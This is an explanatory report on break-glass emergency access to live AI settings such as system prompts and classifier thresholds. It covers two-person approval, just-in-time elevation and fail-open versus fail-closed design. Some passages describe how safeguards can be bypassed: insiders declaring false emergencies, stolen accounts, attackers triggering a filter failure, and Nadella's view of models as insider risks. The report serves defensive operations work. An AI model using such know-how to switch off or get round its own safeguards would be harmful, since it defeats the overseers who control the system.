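# Break-glass emergency access to production AI configuration and its after-the-fact audit

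## AI configuration, two-person control and the need for an emergency route

Production AI configuration consists of the settings that change a live AI system without retraining it, such as the written instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation or the score at which a filter blocks a request. A change to one of these settings can reach every user within seconds, so careful operators require a second person to approve it first. In an emergency, waiting for approval can itself cause harm. Operators therefore build break-glass access, a recorded way for an engineer to act without the approval or authorization normally required, and someone else reviews the action afterwards.

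AI companies have published little about how they run break-glass access. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals and large software operators, which have published more, though a hospital ward differs from an AI service in important ways.

### What the settings contain

The best-known setting is the system prompt. ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025), a European security standard for AI, defines it as a predefined input or set of instructions that guides a model's behaviour, often its tone, rules or operating context. These instructions can be very specific. Those for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, bar the model from mentioning goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless the user's question clearly calls for them (Willison, 2026).

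Other settings are less like prose. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, a guide to managing AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answering), lists tool permissions and decision boundaries alongside system prompts. It advises teams to keep every version so that they can return to an earlier one within minutes. Feature flags turn a function on or off for some or all users. User exemptions loosen the rules for particular people. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) mentions the company's programme that gives life-science professionals a more permissive set of biology safeguards.

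A safeguard is any part of the system meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour. Many safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A wider margin catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic can adjust the margin, and made it wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. The company also relies on access controls, safety training and later monitoring, so one badly set classifier does not leave the model unprotected.

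Configuration changes take effect much faster than changes to the model itself. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

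Mistakes reach users just as fast. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line that the company added to its coding tool's system prompt in April 2026 to shorten long-winded answers. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line four days after shipping it.

### A threshold change, from proposal to live traffic

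Suppose a classifier scores every exchange from 0 to 1, where a higher score means harm is more likely, and the system blocks everything above 0.80. The company's testers find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, and the exchanges that use it score around 0.75. An engineer proposes lowering the threshold to 0.70, which would make the filter stricter. The direction of the change is easy to get backwards, and it is one of the first things a reviewer should check.

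A stricter filter causes more false alarms. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated several of Anthropic's classifiers to block or flag about 0.1% of a set of sample chats. In a trial on live traffic, their final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. On a hypothetical service with ten million exchanges a day, those rates would produce 5,000 and 38,000 flagged exchanges, respectively. The engineer therefore attaches an estimate of how 0.70 would affect ordinary traffic.

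That estimate is only as good as the sample behind it. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, recommends treating the data operators use to set a threshold as part of the detector's security configuration. A poorly chosen sample can produce a threshold that looks sound on average but misses whole families of attack, or one that blocks far more real users than expected. A full review of a threshold change therefore includes the sample as well as the number.

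The route from there is a standard one in large software companies. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter on how Google limits its engineers' permissions, set it out for a configuration file on a group of web servers:

1. The engineer edits the file in a version-control system, which keeps every earlier version.
2. A colleague reads the edit and approves it.
3. Software copies the new file to a few servers, the "canaries", and checks that they are healthy.
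4. The software then moves on to the remaining servers in stages, checking as it goes.

A useful health check for a classifier would cover the refusal rate as well as whether the servers are running. Refusals should rise by roughly the amount the engineer estimated, and a much larger jump should stop the rollout. If nothing goes wrong, the threshold is 0.70 everywhere some hours later.

Configuration changes have often skipped the last two steps. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large number of websites, released its software in monitored stages, starting with its own employees, but sent configuration changes to the whole network at once. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) traces both of the company's big outages in late 2025 to such changes, and commits the company to putting configuration through the same stages as software. Staged rollout and second-person approval are separate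 protections, and an engineer in a hurry may want to skip either or both.

### What the second person is for

Two-person control, which security engineers also call multi-party authorization, is a rule that no one can make a given change alone. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history for Sandia National Laboratories, traces the rule to the protection of financial assets, though most people know it from films in which two officers turn keys to launch a missile.

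Barrett and colleagues give several reasons for two-person control, and three matter most here. A second reader catches mistakes, such as a threshold moved in the wrong direction. A malicious insider has to recruit an accomplice or disguise the change well enough to pass review, and risks discipline either way. An outsider who has stolen one employee's account or taken over one workstation still lacks the second approval.

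Coercion can defeat a safeguard that depends on several people, as Pedersen shows with the 2004 Northern Bank robbery in Belfast. The robbers took hostage the families of two officials who both had keys to the vault, and left with £26.5 million. In the digital equivalent, an attacker compromises many identical workstations and supplies both approvals. Barrett and colleagues suggest requiring a further confirmation from a separate, hardened phone for very risky operations. They also warn that an approval system is of little value if reviewers don't feel able to refuse a manager or a senior engineer.

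Honest, attentive reviewers miss errors too. Around the time of its prompt mistake, Anthropic shipped a bug that made its coding tool forgetful. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews and automated tests, and the company needed more than a week to find the cause. An engineer who bypasses approval in an emergency therefore gives up only partial protection, and any later review needs to be only as effective as the approval it replaces.

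Approval also takes time. Barrett and colleagues describe waiting as a burden on productivity but give no figure for it. The wait must vary widely, since a colleague at the next desk may need two minutes, but at four in the morning the only person who understands the classifier may be asleep. The delay hardly matters for planned work. In summer 2026, Anthropic decided that its biology classifier was blocking too much. It spent several weeks rewriting the rules, collecting comments from experts and retraining the classifier before it let more requests through, and no one was in danger during that time. The retrained classifier cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

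Two versions of the US government's catalogue of security controls differ on whether to require two people's approval when public or environmental safety demands an immediate response. In the current wording, which myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* reproduces, organizations "consider the risk" of requiring it. An operator following this version might keep a second approver on call around the clock. In the version reproduced in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, organizations do not require two people in such cases. Neither version includes a substitute for the second approver.

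### When waiting is dangerous

The most obvious emergency is an outage. Cloudflare's outage on December 5, 2025 lasted about 25 minutes and affected 28% of the applications behind its network. Taking ten more minutes to find an approver would have made it about 40% longer. At an AI company, the fix may be as simple as turning off the feature flag that caused the problem, in which case approval can easily take longer than the repair.

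Active abuse is a different sort of emergency because the damage may be impossible to undo. If someone is using a jailbreak to extract dangerous instructions, a later fix does not take back the answers the model has already given. Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastating effect on power grids or banks. Governments can also require urgent changes. In June 2026, a US export-control order on two of Anthropic's models took effect immediately. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

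Rushed changes can also cause harm, however. Cloudflare triggered its December outage with a change meant to protect customers from a newly found weakness in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The case is good evidence that a protective change can hurt people when it skips the usual checks. It is weak evidence for two-person control in particular, because Cloudflare attributes the damage to the lack of a staged rollout and does not mention a missing approver.

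In the last and most awkward situation, the approval system itself is broken, so even a willing colleague cannot record an approval. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes an outage in which engineers identified the cause within minutes but could not reach the control system they needed to remove it, because the same fault had overloaded that system. Full recovery took more than four hours. Cloudflare also found that its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) links OpenAI's outage to Facebook's in 2021 as part of a recurring pattern in which the failure that takes down a service also takes down its operators' tools.

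### Breaking the glass

Standing access is permission that a person holds all the time, whether or not they are using it. Giving trusted engineers standing access to change anything would remove the wait for approval in an emergency, but it would also remove most of the protection of two-person control, even when there is no emergency. A thief who stole one such account could switch off a safeguard, and a tired engineer could do the same by accident.

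Break-glass access tries to confine that power to emergencies. The name comes from fire alarms that people reach by breaking a pane of glass, which anyone can do, but not without being noticed. In digital systems, using this access triggers alerts and leaves an entry in the audit log, a record of who did what, when and ideally why. The scope of the access differs between operators. Barrett and colleagues describe a mechanism that bypasses the authorization system completely, while at Cloudflare certain people can raise their own level of privilege in severe incidents.

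Such an arrangement depends heavily on the log, but keeping one for AI settings is still only recommended. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) says that developers "should" keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other model configuration, and ETSI adopted the same provision later that year. The code uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements. A reviewer can reconstruct a change from an entry showing that an engineer pushed a particular version of a file but, as Barrett and colleagues point out, not from one showing only that the engineer opened an emergency session.

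Suppose the engineer from the earlier example lowers the threshold to 0.70 alone at 2 a.m., during an attack, and a colleague reads the log at 9 a.m. If the change was wrong, the colleague can restore 0.80 within minutes, and the harm is a night of needless refusals. If the engineer had instead raised the threshold to 0.95, through carelessness or malice, the colleague could restore it just as quickly but could not take back what the model had told people overnight. And if someone had made the change using the engineer's stolen password, the prospect of a review at 9 a.m. might not have deterred them much.

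People disagree about whether break-glass access, in which an engineer makes a change and a second person reviews it later, preserves two-person control or replaces it with something weaker. The second person cannot stop the change before it takes effect. How much that matters depends on what the engineer changed, how soon the reviewer looks at it, and how often engineers use this access.

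## Kinds of emergency change: what they bypass and whether they loosen a safeguard

Break-glass access must meet two conditions that separate it from other ways of acting without the usual approval or authorization. The operator must have built the route beforehand, so an engineer who gets through a gap in the approval system is not using break-glass access. The route must also leave a record, so a reviewer can later find out who acted and, if the log is good, what they changed. Approval is a colleague's agreement to a particular change, while authorization is the system's check that a person may make that kind of change at all. An emergency route can skip either or both, and published definitions differ on which.

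### What an engineer gets to skip

Google's definition is the broadest, a complete bypass that lets an engineer in even when the permission system is broken or wrongly denies access. Barrett and colleagues warn that broad emergency access often also bypasses some or all safety checks, leaving more room for human error. An engineer who wanted to skip only a colleague's approval might also skip the check that would have rejected a threshold of 8.0 typed instead of 0.80.

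Under Cloudflare's arrangement, the authorization system must keep working to decide who may raise their own privilege. Cloudflare's definition is a one-sentence footnote that leaves unclear whether a person with raised privilege still needs a colleague to approve each change.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US government's catalogue of controls, includes an "audited override" of automated access controls, numbered AC-3(10). Each organization specifies the conditions under which people may use the override and the roles that may use it. NIST's examples of conditions are a threat to human life and an event that threatens an organization's critical missions or business functions. Attackers using a jailbreak against a power grid would clearly qualify. A burst of false refusals that annoys a large customer might qualify too, if the company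 defined its business functions broadly, so the control is only as strict as the conditions and roles the company specifies. Older guidance, which Open Security Architecture's *AC-03 Access Enforcement* reproduces, only recommended that organizations consider a controlled, audited, manual override for emergencies.

An engineer who wants to lower a classifier's threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 alone at 2 a.m. could, with a complete bypass, write the new number straight to the servers. With raised privilege, the engineer would probably use the normal tool as a temporary administrator. An audited override would work only if the company had already listed active abuse among its conditions and the on-call engineer among its roles. An operator could also build a narrower bypass that skips a colleague's approval but keeps the permission check, the version history and the staged rollout. None of the three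 definitions requires this narrower design, but it would be enough for most urgent changes to AI settings as long as the tools still work.

### Where the idea came from

Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, starts with a minor emergency in which someone with a deadline arrives early at work, finds the printer's settings broken, and cannot find the administrator. Povey sorts users' possible actions into legitimate, questionable and dangerous. Ordinary access control permits only the legitimate ones. Under what Povey calls optimistic security, the system also permits questionable actions on the assumption that most are honest, logs them, and lets an administrator undo the bad ones later.

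This works only if every questionable action has a compensating action that returns the data to a valid state, and the system writes both to a log that users can add to but not alter. Povey built a prototype that recorded changes to files and could reverse them. Povey thinks the approach suits health care, where it may be worth letting people act and fixing problems afterwards, better than accounting, where the risk of fraud outweighs the convenience.

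The term "break-glass" has a separate history in medicine. *Break-Glass*, a 2004 white paper from the Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee, a group of trade associations for makers of medical imaging equipment, proposed emergency access for cases where normal authentication fails or cannot be completed. Authentication establishes who someone is and comes before authorization. The proposal addressed clinicians who could not log in, not a missing second approver. Fordham University's *Emergency Access via Privileged Access Management Policy* still defines emergency access in much the same way.

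Hospitals later combined the two ideas. *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* describes a system that warns staff they are not authorized when they try to open protected genetic information. They can go ahead in an emergency, knowing that they will have to justify it. But the term also has a milder meaning. The AMA, the largest association of US doctors, describes break-glass functions that require extra authentication and a stated reason before anyone opens a restricted record, such as that of a hospital employee who is also a patient. A nurse treating that colleague might use this function during routine care, so hospital counts of break-glass events can include many that were never emergencies.

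Emergency access can be limited to what the emergency requires. Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, propose a hospital system in which the doctor's emergency request includes the patient's biometric identity and vital signs. The system infers the likely condition and releases only a brief containing the relevant parts of the record. In simulations with synthetic data, it withheld most of the irrelevant material, but they did not test it in a real emergency. An AI company could similarly let an alert about one classifier unlock only that classifier's settings.

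### Arrangements that resemble break-glass access

Several other arrangements also let someone act quickly. They differ mainly in when, if ever, a second person gives approval.

| Arrangement | When a second person approves | How the change looks in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Expedited approval | Before the change, but faster than usual | An ordinary approved change |
| Pre-approved emergency action | Before the emergency, for one defined action | A use of that action |
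| Break-glass access | After the change, if the reviewer agrees with it | An emergency, with an alert |
| Standing access | Never | Routine administrator activity |
| Circumvention | Never | Often nothing at all |

Expedited approval preserves two-person control. An operator that pays a second engineer to answer within five minutes at any hour needs break-glass access much less. Standing administrator rights may give someone the same power as break-glass access, but a reviewer would have to separate the emergency changes from everything else that person did that week.

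Circumvention means going around a control when the operator has provided no route for doing so, as when someone at xAI bypassed the company's review process in May 2025 to change the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. The boundary is less clear when the company itself provides the means. Barrett and colleagues describe two options when everyday tools cannot repair a system. The engineer can use a more powerful tool in a break-glass session, or be given direct access to credentials in a way that prevents reasonable auditing. Handing over credentials this way may be deliberate and well meant, but it leaves too poor a record to count as break-glass access.

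A kill switch is a control that stops a function or a whole system. The term doesn't specify who may use it. An operator could let one person press it, require two people, or put it behind break-glass access.

With pre-approval, the second person judges the change before the emergency, at a calmer time. Alnour, Nuseibeh and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense*, apply this to recurring situations such as a doctor logging in from an ambulance over insecure Wi-Fi. Their software works out several sets of restrictions in advance, each with a different balance between security and lost functions, and an administrator chooses the one that will apply whenever the situation comes up. The weakness is that the real emergency may differ from the one the administrator planned for.

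### Google's red button

Google used a prepared emergency action during a large outage of its cloud services on June 12, 2025. The failure was in Service Control, which checks that each request is authorized and within the customer's usage quota. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from the booking-software company Ventrata, reproduces Google's full incident report.

Two weeks earlier, Google had added code for extra quota checks. The code could not handle blank fields, but the faulty part never ran during the region-by-region rollout. Google had included a "red button" that could turn off that part alone. Then a policy with blank fields was added to the database, which copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing everywhere.

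Engineers were working on the problem within 2 minutes and had found the cause within 10. The red button was ready to roll out at about 25 minutes, and the rollout finished within 40. Some large regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because so many servers were restarting that they overloaded the database they relied on. Even with the switch already built, engineers spent about 30 of the first 40 minutes preparing and distributing the change. Pre-approval removes the wait for a colleague, which may be a small part of the total time.

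It is less certain whether anyone had pre-approved pressing the button. Reviewers presumably accepted the button along with the rest of the code, so pressing it was pre-approved in that sense, but Google does not say who authorized its use or whether a second person had to agree on the day.

The button also removed a control. Google said in its first account, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, that it recovered by bypassing the faulty quota check. Skipping a quota check for a few hours may let some customers use more than their share. If the same button had turned off a filter for weapons instructions, deciding to press it would have been much harder, even with the same engineers and procedure.

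### Loosening and tightening

A loosening change weakens or removes a safeguard, and a tightening change strengthens or adds one. Lowering the classifier's threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 is a tightening change. So is revoking an AI agent's permission to send email, while granting a user an exemption is a loosening change. Changing a feature flag can loosen or tighten, depending on whether the flag controls a safeguard or the thing the safeguard protects against.

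Engineers are tempted to loosen safeguards during outages. If every request has to wait for a classifier that keeps crashing, switching the classifier off may be the fastest way to restore service. On February 27, 2026, a configuration change disrupted the safety filtering service behind all of Google's Gemini models, and customers received errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes (Google Cloud, 2026). An automated alert reached engineers 17 minutes after the trouble started, and they restored the previous configuration and added capacity. Google does not mention any attempt to run the models without the filter, though that might well have been quicker.

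When people are actively using a jailbreak, engineers want to tighten safeguards by lowering a threshold, suspending an exemption or withdrawing a tool.

### The case for letting one person tighten

This difference suggests a simple rule, in which one person may tighten a safeguard in an emergency but two must agree to loosen it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. In an emergency, waiting for a second person can do serious harm.
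2. People acting alone make more bad changes than pairs do, and a malicious insider or a thief can make one on purpose.
3. The harm from a bad tightening mostly stops when someone restores the old setting.
4. The harm from a bad loosening can continue after someone restores the old setting.
5. Engineers can tell beforehand which way a change goes.
6. Therefore one person should be free to tighten, but a loosening should wait for two.

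The fourth premise is the strongest. Povey, the main advocate of acting first and reviewing later, made the same point about computer files. If a user weakens the permissions on an important file and the administrator reverses the change the next day, the administrator "can never be sure" what the user did in the meantime, and the user can claim the change was an accident. Povey considered a rule under which the system would reverse everything done in an emergency session unless the user had undone any such weakening before the session ended. Povey was also wary of letting one person loosen a safeguard alone, and suggested, as future work, requiring several people to request a questionable action.

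The third premise is weaker. Alnour and colleagues point out that a system cannot distinguish a hijacked session from a legitimate one, so any restriction affects both. In hospitals and industrial plants, removing access can affect patients and physical processes, so they want such decisions to stay under accountable human control. An AI filter has the same problem. A stricter threshold stops some attackers, but it also stops some people with urgent, legitimate questions, who may not return after the earlier threshold is restored.

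There is also a hidden premise, that a loosening can afford to wait. A little arithmetic shows when it can. Suppose finding an approver takes *w* hours, and the emergency does *c* units of harm in each of them. Acting alone adds a probability *p* of making a bad change, which then does *h* units of harm an hour for the *t* hours until someone reverses it. Acting alone does less harm on average when

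*c* × *w* > *p* × *h* × *t*

Suppose an attack does 100 units of harm an hour, and an outage or a bout of needless refusals does 40. Waiting for approval takes half an hour, and skipping it adds a 5% chance of an error that lasts until a review seven hours later. If an engineer wants to tighten a safeguard during the attack, waiting allows 50 units of harm and skipping approval adds an expected 14, so the engineer should act immediately. If the engineer wants to loosen a safeguard during the outage, waiting allows 20 units of harm. Skipping approval adds an expected 35, because an error would now expose users to the attack's level of harm, so the engineer should wait. But if a reviewer looks at the change within 20 minutes, the expected harm from error falls to under 2 units, and the loosening should go ahead too.

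The numbers are invented, but they show that the rule depends on reviews being slow as well as on whether a change loosens or tightens a safeguard. They also depend on the engineer being honest. An insider who wants to switch off a filter can declare an emergency at any time and may need only twenty minutes, so I would not give engineers a general permission to loosen safeguards just because review is fast.

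Hospitals do the opposite and let a doctor who breaks the glass make a loosening change alone, even though nobody can make the doctor forget what the record contained. They accept this because a patient can die if the doctor cannot see the record, and because the access usually concerns one patient. A classifier threshold, however, applies to every user at once. A temporary exemption for one verified customer is much closer to the hospital case, so an operator might reasonably let one person grant it.

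Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports the tightening half of the rule, at least in its most extreme form, which is stopping a model. *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported his view that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might err or be compromised, and that an authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. This supports letting one person stop a model, but does not settle who may start it again, which under the rule would take two people. Stopping a model can also do harm, since an agent halted halfway through moving a customer's database could leave the database unusable.

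### Changes that do not fit the rule

Tightening a safeguard can cause an outage, as Cloudflare's protective change did in December 2025. A typo could do the same to an AI service. If the engineer means to lower the filter's threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 but types 0.07, the filter blocks nearly everything, and a rule based only on the direction of the change would allow it. Under that rule, going back to 0.80 would count as a loosening, so the engineer could not fix the typo without waking someone.

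The system could limit solo changes to a tested range, say 0.60 to 0.80, and keep the staged rollout even in an emergency. It could also let the same engineer restore the last setting that two people approved. A separate, clearly labelled stop control would preserve the power Nadella wants without letting anyone shut down the service by mistyping a number.

Returning to an approved setting is not always safe, however. Suppose two people approved version 7 of a filter in March. In May, testers found a jailbreak that it missed, and version 8 fixed the problem. If version 8 starts crashing in June, the obvious repair is to restore version 7, but that would let the jailbreak through again. This rollback is a loosening change compared with the live setting, even though version 7 was approved, because the approval came before anyone knew about the jailbreak. Google does not say whether the configuration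 it restored in February 2026 was stricter or weaker than the one it replaced. Operators could address much of this risk in advance by having the reviewer of each new version record whether the previous one is still fit for emergency use.

Other changes tighten one safeguard and loosen another. During an attack, an engineer might move all traffic to a stricter but slower jailbreak classifier and switch off a self-harm classifier to free up computing power. The safest general policy is to treat a mixed change as a loosening, or to split it and let one person make only the tightening part. Splitting does not work here, because the stricter classifier needs the computing power that the self-harm classifier uses. The engineer could instead accept fewer requests until a second person responds, which keeps both classifiers running but causes a partial outage.

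Changes to system prompts are harder still to classify, because software can compare two thresholds but cannot reliably determine whether new wording loosens or tightens a safeguard. An instruction to refuse all questions about household chemicals might stop a poisoner but also turn away a parent whose child has just swallowed bleach. Having two people review every prompt edit would be cautious, but would slow one of the fastest repairs available, the kind OpenAI used to address ChatGPT's flattery. A company could write and test a few emergency prompts beforehand, so that one person would only have to choose between them.

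### When the classifier itself fails

If a safeguard stops working, the system can fail open, letting requests through unchecked, or fail closed, blocking them until the safeguard works again. *Healthcare fail open vs fail closed* (2013) compares failing open to an emergency exit and notes that many cases that call for it involve human safety.

Large software operators often prefer to fail open. After the Service Control outage, Google planned to redesign the system so that it could still serve requests when one check failed. In November 2025, a bad data file for Cloudflare's bot-detection classifier caused an outage. According to Cloudflare's 2026 account of its repairs, if the system cannot read a new file, it keeps using the old one, which Cloudflare calls failing stale. If there is no old file, it fails open, because customers would rather have some bots on their websites than have the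 sites go down. For other products, Cloudflare chose between failing open and failing closed case by case.

That reasoning does not apply as well to a filter for dangerous requests. Losing bot detection for an hour is a nuisance for most websites, but a patient attacker could get everything they wanted from an hour without a weapons filter. Attackers might also cause the failure deliberately. In Google's February 2026 incident, the new configuration caused trouble only for certain requests, but these eventually reduced the safety filter's capacity enough to disrupt the whole service. If the service had failed open, anyone who worked out which requests did this might have been able to switch off the filter for everyone.

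The service in effect failed closed, because customers got errors, although Google does not say whether it designed the service that way. The incident affected every Gemini model on Google's cloud platform and products that depended on those models, including the AI agent that handles Google Cloud support.

A company could also choose something in between, such as falling back on a simpler, stricter filter, or keeping ordinary conversation available while turning off tools and the riskiest subjects. Alnour and colleagues similarly sort a system's functions into must-have, nice-to-have and optional, and give up the less important ones first. A company with several independent safeguards can also tolerate a minor one failing open.

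Two people can choose the default for each classifier long before it fails. If they choose closed, the service stops when the classifier fails, and an engineer who wants to restore the service by skipping the classifier needs a second person because that change loosens a safeguard. If they choose open, the service keeps running unprotected, and one engineer can shut it off alone, but only after noticing that the classifier has failed.

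## How just-in-time elevation limits emergency access

Under just-in-time elevation, even engineers who may make changes alone have no special permissions by default. They request extra permissions for a stated purpose and receive them for a limited time. Google runs its own services this way, and Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* calls the arrangement eligible membership. An engineer who is eligible for a powerful role has none of its permissions until a colleague approves a temporary grant, which typically lasts less than a day.

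### One elevation, step by step

Google also sells a tool for this, which Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes. An administrator first creates an "entitlement", a rule about who may request which roles, for how long, and with whose approval. Suppose an AI company keeps its classifier thresholds on Google Cloud. At 2 a.m., during an attack, the engineer from the earlier example wants to lower a threshold from 0.80 to 0.70. The elevation would go like this:

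1. The engineer signs in. The company could copy the rule that Google Cloud describes for Google's own staff, who need a trusted device and a physical security key before they can reach customer data.
2. The engineer requests the role that can edit thresholds, asks for one hour, and gives a reason.
3. The tool applies the approval rule. It either activates the role immediately or waits for one or more people to agree.
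4. The tool adds the role to the engineer's account, which may take a few minutes to have any effect. According to Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager*, customers on the higher service tiers can limit the grant to named resources.
5. The engineer changes the threshold.
6. After an hour the tool removes the role. An engineer who finishes early can give it back.
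7. The log keeps the requester's name, the reason, the scope, and the time of each event, including any approval or refusal.

The administrator sets the maximum duration anyone can request for a grant, which can be from 30 minutes to 7 days, according to Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager*. The grant log shows only what the engineer could have changed during that time, so a reviewer also needs the configuration file's history to see what changed.

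The reason in step 2 is the weakest part of Google's tool, because the engineer types it as free text. One sample request in the documentation reads "Emergency service for outage", which software cannot check. A structured justification is a reference that software can check, such as an incident number. Barrett and colleagues want the system to confirm that the number isn't random digits in the right format. A good check would verify that the incident is still open, that it concerns this classifier, and that the engineer is assigned to it. For its more sensitive services, Google requires a reference to an ongoing production emergency.

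A customer can add such a check by making a program one of the approvers and having it look up the ticket. Google Cloud now also accepts AI agents in this role. A program can respond in seconds at any hour, but it does not provide two-person control, and an insider who can open an incident can give it a real incident number. A colleague may know things that are not in the ticket. In another of Google's samples, an approver rejects a request after about a minute and a half because someone has already fixed the problem.

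### Three approval rules

The fastest rule is self-approval with an immediate alert. It prevents very little, because the engineer has the role before anyone else can object. Its value therefore depends on who receives the alert. Google's tool emails the requester when a grant starts, and it also emails the entitlement's administrators if someone has entered their addresses. If an operator turned off approvals and left that field blank, the email about a grant to a stolen account would go only to that account.

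Some operators vary their approval rules by time of day. *Privileged Access Management (PAM)*, a guide for engineers at the marketing-software company Emarsys, requires a peer or manager to approve access during business hours but allows engineers full access without approval during on-call hours. This suits a team whose approvers are asleep at night, but an attacker who knows the rule can strike when no approval is needed.

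The second rule requires approval from another on-call engineer, which keeps the usual protections of two-person control. Approval can be quick. *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* (Beekley and Bird, 2022) describes an engineer who has to route traffic away from a failing region and sends the command to a colleague for approval, which "takes a minute." If the role then takes a few minutes to start working, as it can in Google's commercial tool, self-approval removes only a small part of the delay.

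Two colleagues can still collude. To reduce that risk, G5 Cyber Security's *NIST SP 800-53* reproduces NIST's advice to consider rotating who approves requests. Operators can also mistakenly write a rule that no request can satisfy, such as an entitlement that requires three approvals from a group of two people. The first person to notice may be an engineer in the middle of an outage.

The third rule is confirmation on a separate hardened device, which Google calls three-factor authorization. The engineer sends a request from a desktop computer, and the production service acts on it only after receiving a cryptographically signed approval from a separate service. That service displays the request on the engineer's own locked-down phone and waits for the engineer to confirm it. An attacker who controls every desktop in the company still cannot confirm a request on the phone. Google chose phones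 partly because giving people a second, more trusted workstation had proved expensive and hard to sustain. The rule does not protect against a malicious insider, because the engineer who makes the request also confirms it.

| Threat | Self-approval with an alert | Second on-call engineer | Separate hardened device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Someone may notice afterwards | Often caught | Caught only if the engineer rereads the request |
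| Malicious insider | Someone may notice afterwards | Stopped, unless the colleague helps | Not stopped |
| One compromised workstation | Someone may notice afterwards | Stopped | Stopped |
| Many compromised workstations | Someone may notice afterwards | Not stopped | Stopped |

Barrett and colleagues suggest combining the last two, with the requester confirming on a phone and a colleague approving on an ordinary web page. That would be a sensible requirement for switching off a filter for weapons instructions, because the harm can't be undone. Theft of a model's weights can't be undone either, and Anthropic requires two-party control to guard against it. Self-approval with a working alert is probably enough for lowering a threshold within a tested range.

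### Approving an action or a session

The second engineer, who approves the request, can judge only what it shows. If someone requests an hour as storage administrator because of an emergency, the approver can check that there is an emergency and that the requester is on call, but not what the requester will do with the hour. If the request is to set the jailbreak classifier's threshold to 0.70, the approver can check the number, the direction of the change and the classifier, and knows that approval permits nothing else. Barrett and colleagues say that an approver of one narrow action "can have much more confidence in precisely what they are authorizing".

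Google limits direct access to production machines with safe proxies, programs that run commands on engineers' behalf. According to Google, engineers can use them to get a risky command reviewed, approved and run without opening a session on the machine. Harmless commands, such as listing how much memory a service is using, can run without approval. On Beekley and Bird's team, each approval allows an engineer to run one specific command once. After the team began to enforce its rules on production changes in 2022, the number of these manual commands fell by half from the year before. That figure comes from one team, which was also improving its automation, so narrow approvals may not explain much of the drop.

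Narrow approval works badly when nobody knows what the repair will involve. An engineer hunting for the cause of a strange outage might run thirty commands, and at a minute each, the approvals alone would take half an hour. Barrett and colleagues accept approving broad access as a break-glass mechanism for very unusual actions. When an operator can tolerate the delay, they suggest routing the engineer through a monitored proxy that reaches only the relevant machines and sends each command to a colleague for approval.

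Most emergency changes to AI settings are predictable enough that an operator can build a narrow access request for each common one in advance. Broad sessions would then be reserved for failures in the underlying systems.

### How much exposure elevation removes

Suppose 20 engineers have standing access throughout a 30-day month. This creates 20 × 24 × 30 = 14,400 person-hours in which a slip or a stolen account could change a live setting. If they instead use twelve one-hour grants that month, the exposure is 12 person-hours, or 1,200 times less. The exposure depends heavily on the length of the grants, and twelve grants at Google's seven-day maximum would total 2,016 person-hours.

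For accidents, the figure of 12 person-hours is about right, because an engineer who pastes a command into the wrong window at any other time will get an error message. For theft, the exposure depends on the approval rule. If engineers can approve their own requests, a thief who can sign in as any of the 20 engineers can activate the role at any hour, so all 14,400 person-hours are still exposed, although activation now sets off an alert. Google Cloud says much the same about another of its methods, in which users can elevate their own access at any time but are less likely to change something sensitive by accident. Exposure to theft falls close to 12 person-hours only when the thief must also get past a second person or a second device.

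### When the permission expires and the change does not

When the engineer's grant ends at 3 a.m., the threshold stays at 0.70, which may be what everyone wants. But if the engineer had also used the hour to exempt a large customer from the classifier, the exemption would remain too, possibly for months. An attacker can exploit this by using a short grant to create lasting access. Google Cloud warns that someone with a command line on a production service could copy its credentials and use them to keep access to the service.

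The obvious remedy is to give the change an end date as well. An expiring override takes precedence over the normal setting until a stated time, then the system reverts. Microsoft similarly lets its cloud customers set an end date on exemptions from their policies. After that date, the system keeps the exemption on file but stops applying it. However, the end date is optional, and an engineer in a hurry will often skip an optional field. An AI company could require one for any exemption created through the emergency route.

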